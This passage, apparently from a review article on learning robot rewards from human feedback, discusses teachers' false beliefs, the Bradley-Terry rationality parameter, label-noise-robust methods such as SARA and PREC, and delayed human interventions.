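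The evidence for the second step is weaker than for the first, because Shaheen and colleagues assigned the instructions at random but could not assign the beliefs. Caution might lead a person both to rate the edge as risky and to avoid it. They reduced this problem by measuring each person's beliefs and route choices before giving the instructions and adjusting for them.

The pattern did not differ significantly between preferences, corrections and off-switch interventions, so switching from preferences to another kind of feedback is unlikely to solve the problem.

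### Beliefs about how the robot learns

People who teach a robot may also misunderstand what it learns from them. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) asked 150 people online to teach a virtual robot a puzzle similar to sudoku, with tokens that varied in colour, shape and size. In each of up to 25 rounds, participants showed the robot three tokens and typed what they meant to teach. The robot learned only from the tokens. Three blue tokens taught it the concept "blue", and three tokens of different shapes taught it that shapes should differ.

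One group of 50 received feedback based on a mismatch score. A language model matched the typed intention to the puzzle's concepts, and the software calculated

$$S=1-\frac{\text{number of learned concepts that the person intended}}{\text{number of concepts learned}}$$

A score of 0 meant a perfect match. Someone who wanted to teach "large" but showed three small tokens scored 1, even though the robot had learned "small". Rounds in which the robot learned nothing also scored 1, and the feedback used the average score over all rounds so far. A second group found out only whether the robot had learned anything, and a third received no score.

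The mismatch group taught the robot best, averaging 10.5 out of 13, compared with 9.5 for the simple-feedback group and 8.9 for the no-score group. Its advantage over the no-score group was clear (p = 0.003). Its advantage over the simple-feedback group was barely significant in a one-sided test and would not have been significant in a two-sided test.

The mismatch group did not report a better understanding of how the robot learned. Their ratings of whether they had a correct mental model averaged 2.1 on a five-point scale, against 2.2 and 2.3 for the other groups. They also found the feedback slightly less helpful than the simple-feedback group did, and all three groups were very frustrated. Richter and colleagues suggest that the score helped because people got no praise for teaching something by accident, and such praise could have encouraged a bad strategy.

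### Modelling beliefs or correcting them

Software can allow for a person's false beliefs if it can estimate them. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) inferred people's beliefs about how a game worked from the way they played it. These inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real dynamics did. The method attributes poor play mainly to false beliefs, so it can go wrong when people understand the game but plan badly.

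For comparisons between clips, Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the bootstrapped return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

$V(s_T)$ is the person's own estimate, correct or not, of the reward still to come after the clip. By learning $r$ and $V$ together, the software can separate what people want from what they expect. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The software recovered the same reward from both, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per answer, and at that rate 15,000 comparisons would take 13 to 21 hours.

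The software needs fewer comparisons when the clips end in the same state, because $V$ cancels out. It would still learn the wrong reward in the ledge example, because both routes end at the goal and the teacher's mistake is about what happens along the way.

Lang and Forré provide a more general theory, in which people judge behaviour by features such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. To credit approval to what the person thought had happened, the software needs information about which features matter and how strongly the person believes each one is present. Some ambiguity may remain even then. For example, if a person always believed that the hand had done both or neither of grasping and lifting the ball, the software could infer the combined value of the two from the person's answers, but not the value of each.

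Nobody has a complete list of the features a person uses, so a belief model will be approximate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives some reason to think an approximate model could be good enough. In its simulations of people who underestimated the chance of unintended movements, small errors in predicting their behaviour led to small errors in the learned reward.

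The alternative is to inform people, which requires someone who knows the facts and can explain them. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling people about the robot's limitations, such as a vehicle's wide turning circle, and showing them its current behaviour between rounds of questions. They stress that the examples must be representative, because hiding failures would manipulate the answers. More demanding lessons may not carry over to a new task, as with the regret training that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested.

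Showing people a robot's current behaviour can also mislead them. A robot moves clumsily early in training, but under the theory, people should consider what it will be able to do afterwards. If they judge it by its early attempts, they may underrate it, which was the most damaging mistake in the grid simulation. Shaheen and colleagues also point out that a cautious person may never let the robot try the action that would prove it safe.

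When the facts are known, informing people is a better first step than modelling their beliefs. It takes less work, and the experiments by Dandekar and by Shaheen show that a short video or a few sentences can change people's answers. Modelling beliefs is more useful for existing datasets, whose contributors can no longer be briefed, and when people remain unconvinced.

### From games to physical robots

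The people in these experiments judged a simulated car, planned routes for a game character or taught a virtual robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead studied 60 people supervising a physical robot arm as it tried to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm to correct it. Without help, the arm would have succeeded 75% of the time for half the participants and 25% for the other half.

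Wang and colleagues report that people failed to correct 2.8% of the capable arm's mistakes and 11.3% of the poor arm's. People also made unnecessary corrections to 9.8% of the capable arm's successful attempts, compared with 2.0% of the poor arm's. The researchers had expected people to trust the capable arm and overlook its mistakes. They suggest that people instead hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

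These figures conflict with the share of uncorrected attempts that the same paper reports were mistakes. Based on the rates above, that share should be about 26% for the poor arm and 1% for the capable one, but the paper reports 4.1% and 7.1%. Swapping the two arms' labels throughout would make the figures agree much better and would reverse the conclusion. The study is evidence that a physical robot's record affects how people correct it, but the direction of the effect is uncertain.

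Beliefs probably influence feedback on physical robots too, because people still have to anticipate what the robot will do. The effect is much less likely to be the same size. Shaheen and colleagues told people that the ground was either completely safe or extremely slippery, and never showed them what happened. Someone working with a robot arm usually has a vaguer idea of how firmly it can grip, and can watch it hold or drop things.

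The driving and route-planning studies examined only the feedback people gave, so they do not show how much worse a robot becomes when its teachers hold false beliefs about it. To test this directly, researchers could show two groups the same clips of a physical arm but tell only one group what the gripper can hold. They could then train a reward model on each group's answers and compare the resulting robots.

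## Human error as a single noise parameter, and the cost of getting it wrong

A false belief biases a person's answers in one direction, for example towards routes that stay away from a ledge. Most reward-learning software instead treats every answer that contradicts the person's reward function as a random error, and describes all these errors with one number, the rationality parameter β of the Bradley-Terry model.

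Suppose clip A is worth 2 points more than clip B, and a person has β = 0.5. The model predicts that they choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. Errors become more common as the clips get closer in value. The person is right 98% of the time with a gap of 8 points, but only 52% of the time with a gap of 0.2. The better clip always has a better-than-even chance of being chosen, however small the gap, because the model has no term for a bias towards one kind of clip.

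Random slips therefore average out. In 100 answers about A and B, the share choosing A will usually fall within about 9 percentage points of 73%, and in 10,000 answers, within about 1 percentage point. Collecting more answers doesn't correct a shared misjudgement. If people overlook a hard landing in B and judge B to be 1 point better than A, they choose B 62% of the time, and more answers only increase the software's estimated probability that B is better.

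*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives an example of the harmless kind of error. Its experimenters drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% differed from those a perfect teacher would give. Learning still followed the predicted trend, though less closely, and they suspect that the noise needs more samples to average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about people who judge the output of language models, argues that a reward model will learn any bias its raters share, and that a larger dataset does not reliably prevent this.

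### Why comparisons alone cannot reveal β

If the software assumes β = 1 and A is chosen 73% of the time, it infers a gap of 1 point instead of 2. More answers make that estimate more precise but no closer to 2. With comparisons from one person this does no harm, since every gap is estimated at half its true size and the best policy stays the same. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) discusses Boltzmann rationality, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to choices among any number of options. Since choices depend only on β times the reward gap, the paper concludes that no value of β is right or wrong until something else fixes the scale of the reward.

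Comparisons can still show that one person is more reliable than another. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates a separate β for each crowd worker together with the rewards. After each round of fitting, the method rescales the rewards to a standard size, which fixes the overall scale and leaves the ratio between two workers' β values unchanged.

The assumed β starts to matter when software combines different kinds of feedback. Suppose that keeping a cup level is worth 2 points to someone and saving ten seconds is worth 1.5. The software learns the first value from the person's answers to comparisons, where β is 0.5, and the second from their pushes on the robot's arm, where β is 1. If it assumes β = 1 for both, it infers values of 1 and 1.5, and the robot will tilt the cup to save ten seconds.

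The same thing can happen with comparisons alone if tilting is harder to see than slowness, because people then answer questions about tilting less reliably. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets β vary from question to question. It also adds a term for the choice a person would make by default, which reflects prior expectations and how eye-catching each option is. This term shifts the choice without scaling with the reward, so it can represent a bias toward an option that no value of β can capture.

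A prior belief about the reward can also fix the scale. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to A being better by exactly 2 points and to B being better by exactly 2 points. A is better, but the person chooses B by mistake. If the software assumes β = 0.5, the probability it assigns to A being better falls to 27%. With β = 1 it falls to 12%, and with β = 10 it falls to about one in 500 million, so a single mistaken answer would almost rule out the correct reward.

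### Fitting β to people

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) measured how much misjudging β, the parameter for how rational a person is, harms reward learning. To estimate β, they gave a person a known reward function, asked for feedback that followed it, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that value to learn an unknown reward.

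Ghosal and colleagues tested fitting β in small grid worlds where the reward depended on the colour of each cell, with 1,000 candidate reward functions. Simulated people gave 20 pieces of calibration feedback, then 5 pieces about the unknown reward. When these people were very noisy, fitting β led to much better behaviour than assuming β = 1, and did about as well as knowing the true value. Overestimating β did serious damage, while underestimating it did little, so they advise erring on the low side.

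They support this advice with a proof that, after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also argue that a low estimate of β is safe when people never err, because the true reward then fits the choices best whatever β the software assumes. The second argument has a gap, because a reward function with larger differences between the options would make the same choices even more probable. The advice therefore rests mainly on the simulations.

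A low estimate can also impair learning when the robot chooses which kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, people were much more reliable at comparisons (β = 10) than at demonstrations (β = 0.1). Software that used β = 1 for all feedback underestimated the reliability of the comparisons, and choosing requests with the correct values improved learning considerably. When simulated people were equally reliable at both, demonstrations were more informative if people made few mistakes, and comparisons were more informative if they made many. A noisy demonstrator may produce many different paths, most of which reveal little about the reward, whereas a comparison can be limited to two paths that differ in a useful way.

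Seven people then gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned reward functions, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. For each reward, fitting β to a person's feedback on the other four improved learning from demonstrations, and helped most when the software could choose between the two kinds of feedback. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study was very small, and it assumes that people are as reliable when they follow an assigned reward as when they express their own wishes.

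Fitting β can partly compensate for biases that β does not describe. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who cared mainly about the best moment of an experience, or who overrated the chance of good outcomes. For demonstrations, a fitted β did better than the default in the first two cases but not the third. Even where it helped, the software often did much worse than it did with a correct model of the bias. A low β makes the software give less weight to biased feedback, but does not correct the direction of the bias.

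*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this idea to individual human comparisons of language model outputs, giving less weight to those that a cognitive bias has probably affected. In the Bradley-Terry loss, the size of the gradient with respect to the reward difference is β times the prediction error, so the largest possible gradient from a comparison with β = 0.1 is a tenth of that from one with β = 1. This works only if the software can identify which comparisons are likely to be biased.

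### When the errors have a pattern

If software has an exact model of a person's irrationality, that irrationality can help it infer the reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with one bias each, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated sense of control, and calculated how much each demonstrator's behaviour revealed about the reward.

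In one simulation, a driver had one of four reward functions, which put different weights on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the merge revealed almost nothing about the driver's reward function. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. Software that knew the driver's planning horizon typically gave the true reward function a probability of 50% for the short-sighted driver and 25%, no better than chance, for the far-sighted one.

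In small random problems, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses revealed more about what the person wanted than perfect rationality did, at some strength and with enough data. But software that wrongly modelled a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. Software that assumes ordinary noise infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one.

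Chan and colleagues found that an approximate model of a person's bias was often enough. Software that modeled the right type of bias at the wrong strength usually learned more than software that modeled the bias as noise. So did software that used the wrong one of two mathematical forms of short-sightedness. Some of the damage in the noise-only condition may have come from setting β too high. Chan and colleagues fixed it at 10 there, and Ghosal and colleagues later showed how harmful an overestimate can be.

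These people were simulated and gave demonstrations. A planning bias might matter less when someone compares two finished clips, unless they also judge how well the robot could do afterwards, as the regret model assumes.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, shows that in the worst case there is no useful limit on the harm a slightly wrong human model can do. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, it is possible to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the software assumes, in every state and under every reward, but whose true reward is very far from the one inferred. This person's behaviour differs from the model only at the recorded actions. For example, they might steer normally, except that under one particular reward they are vastly more likely to choose an angle extremely close to 12.3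 degrees. The range of angles is so narrow that their overall behaviour barely changes, but if 12.3 degrees is in the data, it dominates the inference.

Real people are unlikely to behave like this, and under two assumptions the error has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the set of numbers that defines the true reward, and $\tilde\theta$ is the set the software infers. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ is from the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the states the person visits. If $c=1$ and this divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2.

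The first assumption is that the data would single out one reward if the human model were correct. Comparisons between clips of equal length violate it unless the software fixes the zero point of the reward. The second is strong log-concavity, with strength $c$. Roughly, if raising the reward for something makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but the biases they simulated mostly satisfied it.

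The researchers also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They trained a policy to imitate ten people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted their assumed model of the player from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank steadily. The test was easy because the reward had only one unknown number and the "person" was an average of ten players.

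These results are compatible with the worse ones that Chan and colleagues reported, because modelling a short-sighted person as far-sighted but noisy is a large error, while misjudging how short-sighted they are may be a small one. A small error in the reward can still grow later, because in some environments the robot earns reward by exploiting the part that is wrong.

### Choices among many similar paths

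β also fails to capture how people treat similar options. Suppose a person can walk around an obstacle on the left or the right and likes both paths equally. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 50%. If two more paths appear on the right, almost identical to the first, the model gives each of the four paths 25%, so the predicted chance of going left falls by half. No value of β changes this, because the paths have equal rewards.

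Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a model that divides each path's weight by the number of paths like it:

$$p(\xi)\ \propto\ \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\int s(\xi,\bar\xi)\,d\bar\xi}$$

The similarity $s(\xi,\bar\xi)$ between paths $\xi$ and $\bar\xi$ approaches zero as their features diverge. Three nearly identical paths on the right then share the weight of one path, so the chance of going left stays close to 50%.

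In an online study, one group of people saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% chose the left one. A second group of 37 people saw one good path on the left and three on the right, and 41% (about 15 people) chose left. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted 23% (about 9 people) and LESS predicted 47.5% (about 18). The data ruled out the Boltzmann prediction but not the LESS one, although the group was too small to show that LESS was exactly right.

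Twelve people later guided a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a mug, on tasks such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. The software could not consider every possible path, so it compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. On the laptop task, inferences based on LESS varied less from sample to sample than those based on the Boltzmann model when the samples contained up to 100 paths. With 300 or more paths, the two models were equally consistent. When Bobu and colleagues pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The study had no true reward to check against, so it doesn't show which model was more accurate.

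When a teacher compares only two clips, LESS reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, because similarity is symmetric and both clips' weights shrink equally. LESS makes a difference for demonstrations and physical corrections, where a person chooses among a continuous range of paths.

### Methods that tolerate wrong labels

Some methods try to limit the damage from wrong labels instead of modelling how people err. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 by assuming that 10% of answers are random. *RIME* looks for labels to which the reward model assigns very low probability, then discards some and reverses others. TREND, a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues, trains three reward models that select trustworthy labels for one another. According to *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, RIME performed well with up to 30% of labels flipped at random and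 TREND with up to 40%, although TREND also needed demonstrations. Both depend on a reward model that is already good enough to identify bad labels.

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, gave up pairwise comparison altogether. Their method, SARA, puts every clip that won its comparison into one set and every clip that lost into another. Tied clips go into both. Training then repeats the following steps:

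1. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers.
2. The software splits each set at random into two halves, and a second network summarises each half as a single vector.
3. Training adjusts both networks so that the two "preferred" vectors become more alike, the two "non-preferred" vectors become more alike, and the preferred ones move away from the non-preferred ones.

Because the halves change every time, the networks have to find features that most preferred clips share. A few bad clips in the preferred set have little in common with the rest and so have little influence. After training, the software summarises the whole preferred set as one fixed vector, $z^*_p$. The robot's reward at time $t$ is the cosine similarity between that vector and the summary $z_t$ of what it has done so far:

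$$r_t=\cos(z_t,z^*_p)$$

This equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Splitting the pairs into a preferred set and a non-preferred set discards the record of which clip beat which. Suppose one comparison was between clips worth 3 and 2 points and another between clips worth 8 and 6. The 3-point clip then goes in the preferred set even though it is worth less than the 6-point clip in the non-preferred set. With many random pairs, the preferred clips are still better on average.

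Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on existing datasets of 100 to 500 labelled pairs, after reversing 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. They compared it with three other methods: the Preference Transformer, which fits a Bradley-Terry reward model; a variant of the Preference Transformer that ignores the worst-fitting labels; and DPPO, which learns a policy without a reward model. The table shows their results averaged over six datasets of hopping, walking and kitchen tasks, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

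| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| Preference Transformer, ignoring worst-fitting labels | 75.4 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 64.4 |
| DPPO | 69.5 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 51.7 |

SARA's average score hardly changed as the share of reversed labels rose from 0% to 20%. With few reversed labels, it was only about one point ahead of the Preference Transformer, and Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that its advantage is stability more than peak performance. They attribute this stability to learning from sets of clips. A variant that learned from single clips supports their explanation, since it scored 64 on one hopping dataset with 20% of labels reversed, while SARA scored 83.

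Some of the differences are probably due to chance. On one hopping dataset, DPPO's score fell from 108 to 29 when the share of reversed labels rose from 0% to 20%, then recovered to 55 at 40%. The statistical test behind the claim that SARA beat every rival treated 24 results as independent, although they came from only six datasets. The researchers added no errors in the 0% column, but people had labelled most of these clips, so the data already contained any mistakes they had made.

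### Whether random flips resemble human mistakes

Reversing labels at random, as B-Pref's Mistake teacher does, is an even cruder model of human error than β. Someone who follows the Bradley-Terry model rarely gets an easy comparison wrong, whereas a random flip is as likely to reverse an obvious answer as a close one. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise* (Li, Kethireddy and Das) compared random flips with errors that depended on what the clips contained. It used RIME to train three simulated robots on computed labels, 10% to 40% of which were wrong.

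Patterned errors were sometimes easier to handle than random ones. With 40% of labels wrong, Walker scored 360 when the errors fell on similar clips and 120 when they fell at random. Similar clips usually differ little in reward, so mislabelling them teaches the robot little that is false. The pattern was also harmless when a small vision-language model acted as the teacher in a pole-balancing task. It labelled 46% of comparisons wrongly, mostly when the images looked alike. The agent trained on its labels scored −201, compared with −2,237 for the same share of random errors (closer to zero is better).

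Other patterns of error did more harm. When the errors fell on the pairs where the reward model's predictions were least certain, the simulated Cheetah earned 182 points with 30% of labels wrong, compared with 473 for random flips. Labels for those pairs were the most informative for training the reward model. But this test is harsher than human error would be under the Bradley-Terry model, because it reversed every label in the uncertain group, while a person who found those pairs close would still get at least half of them right.

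With 10% of labels wrong, Li and colleagues report that patterned errors were harder than random ones in 83% of cases. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. They also report that RIME was the best of four algorithms in 6% of tests on Cheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on a four-legged robot, although the other three had no defence against wrong labels. If all four had been equally good, each would have come first in 25% of tests, so RIME did worse than chance on Cheetah but better on the other two.

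No people took part in this study, so it shows that the pattern of errors matters but not which pattern people produce. Researchers often justify their error rates by how often labellers disagree, which Rajaram and colleagues put at about 25%. Two people who each make random mistakes 15% of the time would disagree at about that rate. But the disagreement rate doesn't capture errors that labellers share. If a fifth of the comparisons include a fast robot that lands hard, and everyone overlooks the landing, labellers will agree on the wrong answer in 20% of comparisons. SARA would not protect against these errors, because hard landings would become part of what the preferred clips have in common.

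Human labels can also contradict a reward function more often than random answers would. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's labels contradicted the task reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset of a robot hand manipulating a pen, and in 55% in another. The paper calls this noise and imitates it by flipping labels at random on another task. But random answers would contradict the reward only 50% of the time. Unless the excess is due to chance, the people who labelled the pen clips were judging by a different standard.

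## How feedback varies with the person, the moment and the interface

Two people can want different things from the same robot, and one person may give different feedback an hour later or through a different interface. A simulated teacher varies in these ways only if a researcher programs it to. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that human models should therefore be personal, contextual and dynamic. A personal model accounts for personality and prior knowledge. For example, a novice who can't demonstrate a task well may still be able to judge how well it was done. A contextual model accounts for the setting and its norms, since a doctor may check an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. A dynamic model accounts for how people learn, tire and lose interest during a session.

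Their paper poses research questions and reports no experiments. They concede that more realistic human models will probably make learning harder. Whether the realism is worth the added difficulty depends on how much feedback varies with the person, the moment and the interface.

### Opposite tastes in one reward

Suppose a robot in a corridor can pass people quickly, pass them slowly, or stop until they have gone by. Ten people value a quick pass at 2 points and a slow one at 0, and ten others value them the other way round. Everyone values stopping at 1.2. With β = 1, the first group chooses a quick pass over stopping 69% of the time and the second group 23% of the time, so the pooled answers favour stopping 54% to 46%. Stopping beats a slow pass by the same margin.

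A reward model fitted to all the answers scores stopping 0.16 points higher than the other two options, so the trained robot always stops. Stopping is nobody's first choice and gives each person 1.2 points. A separate robot for each group would give each person 2 points.

Groups of unequal size cause a different problem. If twelve people like quick passes and eight like slow ones, the pooled answers favour a quick pass over a slow one by 58% to 42%, and over stopping by 51% to 49%. Training favours the behaviour with the highest reward, however small its lead, so the robot always passes quickly and the other eight people get the behaviour they like least.

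A separate reward model for each person would avoid this, but each model would have to learn from very few answers. Getting every model approved could also be impractical. US rules for powered leg exoskeletons require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which a manufacturer could hardly repeat for every wearer. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* proposes a compromise called PREC, which sorts users into a few groups and trains one reward model and one policy for each group. The manufacturer chooses the number of groups.

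Users label single clips as good or bad, and different users can label different clips. PREC then works as follows:

1. A neural network learns to predict how the robot's state changes after each action, using everyone's clips but none of their labels. Mistaken labels therefore cannot distort its description of behaviour.
2. The software adds a small reward model for each group on top of this network.
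3. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's labels.
4. It retrains each reward model, mainly on the labels of the group's members, and returns to step 3. After eight rounds, it trains the policies.

Suppose a user has labelled three clips good, good and bad. Group A's model gives these labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.39. Group B's model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.08. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user belongs to A is $0.39/(0.39+0.08)$, or 83%.

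A group with two members would have very few labels to learn from, so PREC also counts everyone else's labels at a twentieth of the normal weight. With 30 users, the other 28 together count as much as 1.4 members.

The main tests used 30 scripted users, who each gave 50 or 100 labels on simulated walking and running robots. When PREC sorted these users into five groups, its silhouette score, which measures how much closer users are to their own group than to the nearest other group, was 0.54, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative. With two groups, the scores were almost equal, at 0.64 and 0.62. The policies for three or five groups satisfied users better than a single pooled policy or a separate policy for each user, both on average and among the worst-off 30%. This largely held when the researchers corrupted some labels.

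The scripted users were more alike than real people may be. For Walker, they all valued energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait, and differed only in how much weight they gave each. None disliked what another liked, so pooling might do more harm among people with opposite tastes. They also all called a clip good if its score exceeded 0.5. Two real people with the same taste but different standards would label many clips differently, and PREC might put them in different groups. The researchers leave tests with real people to future work.

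People's expertise and motivation may also affect their labels. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that a researcher wants good data for their own project, while a hired worker may want to finish quickly and can do so by giving the same answer repeatedly. In one language study they cite, researchers and hired workers agreed on only 38% of answers in one task and 46% in another. But the researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time, so carelessness among hired workers cannot explain all of the disagreement.

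### Teaching changes as the robot learns

In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) asked 34 people how they would help a robot that was learning by trial and error. Participants watched a simulated cleaning robot avoid vases on a grid and a simulated arm push a box of medication towards a patient. Each robot appeared in three videos, one each from early, middle and late in training. After each video, participants wrote what they would do, which produced 204 answers.

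The researchers sorted the contents of these answers into triggers, objectives, signals and strategies, which gave their TOSS framework its name. A trigger is what prompts a person to step in, and an objective is what they want to change. A signal is how they would communicate this, for instance by praise or demonstration, and a strategy is their overall approach.

The triggers complicate reward learning because some people judged the robot by what the task required, and others by whether it had improved. Someone who judges by improvement can praise a clumsy movement early in training and criticize the same movement later. These answers would be contradictory training data for a reward model whose only input is the movement. Asking people to compare two clips reduces the problem if both come from the same stage of training, because the person can apply one standard to both.

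Many participants also wanted to help in ways that a comparison doesn't allow. They suggested giving the robot a map, fitting a better gripper, removing some of the vases, or leaving the robot alone to practise. Nobody taught a robot in the study and the question set no limits on the help, so these answers only describe what people would like to do. People might behave differently if they could only choose between two clips.

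People who teach robots adapt to what the robot appears to have learned. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of human–robot teaching and classified each by how often the robot updated its knowledge: never, once after the session, at intervals during it, or continuously. It then compared the timing of these updates with what the teacher could see.

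In some of the studies, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and apparent responsiveness still led people to change their demonstrations, exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing. In another study, the robot learned only after the session. People in the condition where it moved to a new position between demonstrations considered varied demonstrations more important and provided more diverse data.

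These effects could change which algorithm performs better. Suppose two algorithms perform equally well with computed labels, but one visibly improves the robot after every few answers and the other only after a hundred. People might teach the first robot with more care. With a simulated teacher or a dataset of existing answers, the quality of the feedback would be the same for both. The review makes this plausible but does not measure it. Its 20 studies came from the reference list of a single overview and used different robots and tasks. Some also changed the learning algorithm along with the timing of its updates.

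### When a correction comes late

In some methods, a person supervises the robot and takes control when it makes a mistake. The software learns from the person's actions and sometimes from the timing of the takeover. People often react late because they are distracted, the error builds up slowly, or they expect the robot to recover.

Suppose a car starts to drift at step 10, and the supervisor takes over at step 30, just before the car would hit a tree. If the software penalises only the five steps before the takeover, it leaves the earlier drift that caused the trouble unpenalised. If it penalises all the steps before the takeover, it also penalises the good driving before the drift. The supervisor's own driving doesn't solve this problem, because it shows how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road.

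Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, ask the supervisor to say roughly how late each takeover was. There are four levels, from 1 for a minor slip to 4 for a takeover that came too late to prevent a crash. The level $\alpha$ represents how much accumulated error the supervisor tolerated. If $C(\sigma)$ is the total error in a clip, the supervisor took over during clip $i$ but not clip $j$, and $\alpha_i\ge\alpha_j$, then

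$$C(\sigma_i)>\alpha_i\ \ge\ \alpha_j\ \ge\ C(\sigma_j)$$

If the supervisor takes over while tolerating error up to level 3, that clip was worse than one they left alone while tolerating only level 2. A clip that prompted a takeover at level 1 cannot be ranked against one left alone at level 3, because the second could contain more error or less. The software uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a cost function to the valid comparisons. It can then penalise an action that keeps appearing before takeovers, however many steps earlier it occurs.

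Zhu and colleagues compared their method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), with HG-DAgger, which only imitates the supervisor's actions. Human experts supervised the car in three driving simulations. The table shows how often the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side, and how well it performed the task.

| | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
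| Runs ending in failure, HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Runs ending in failure, LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |
| Task result, HG-DAgger | distance 510 | 61% completed | 52% completed |
| Task result, LfDI | distance 928 | 72% completed | 51% completed |

The highway result overstates the benefit of allowing for delay, because LfDI also learned from extra runs that nobody supervised. Without this extra data, 50% of its runs ended in failure, still far below 85%. The failure rate was 58% when the researchers replaced the supervisors' estimates of lateness with rough target levels. The researchers had given supervisors these targets as guidance and raised them as the car improved, so some of the delay was deliberate. They do not report how many people took part.

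A separate test isolated the effect of delay by having a computed expert supervise a simulated humanoid robot. With the same amount of data, HG-DAgger's average return was about 20% lower when the expert intervened late (3,343) than when it intervened early (4,165).

Comparisons between clips avoid this particular problem because people answer after watching both. But their answers don't identify the moment that mattered either.

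### Fatigue and practice

There is little evidence on how fatigue affects people who teach robots. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had tried to quantify this effect in reinforcement learning. They cite survey research in which people answered very differently late in a long session. Practice may have the opposite effect, since the robot and its task are often unfamiliar at first and the questions soon become repetitive.

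Preference-based training makes these effects hard to separate. A survey researcher can shuffle the questions so that each is equally likely to come late. Researchers cannot do this with clips in robot learning, because the late clips do not exist until the robot has learned from the early answers. If people agree with the oracle less in the final round, they may be tired or applying a different standard, or the clips may be harder to compare. Researchers could repeat some of the first pairs near the end of the session. Since the clips would be the same, less consistent answers would suggest that the person had changed.

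The order of questions can also affect people's answers even when they aren't tired. People judge something by how it differs from what they have just seen, which psychologists call a contrast effect. A stumbling robot may look competent after several clips of falls. In simulation, the oracle judges each pair independently of the previous ones.

### Virtual reality and flat screens

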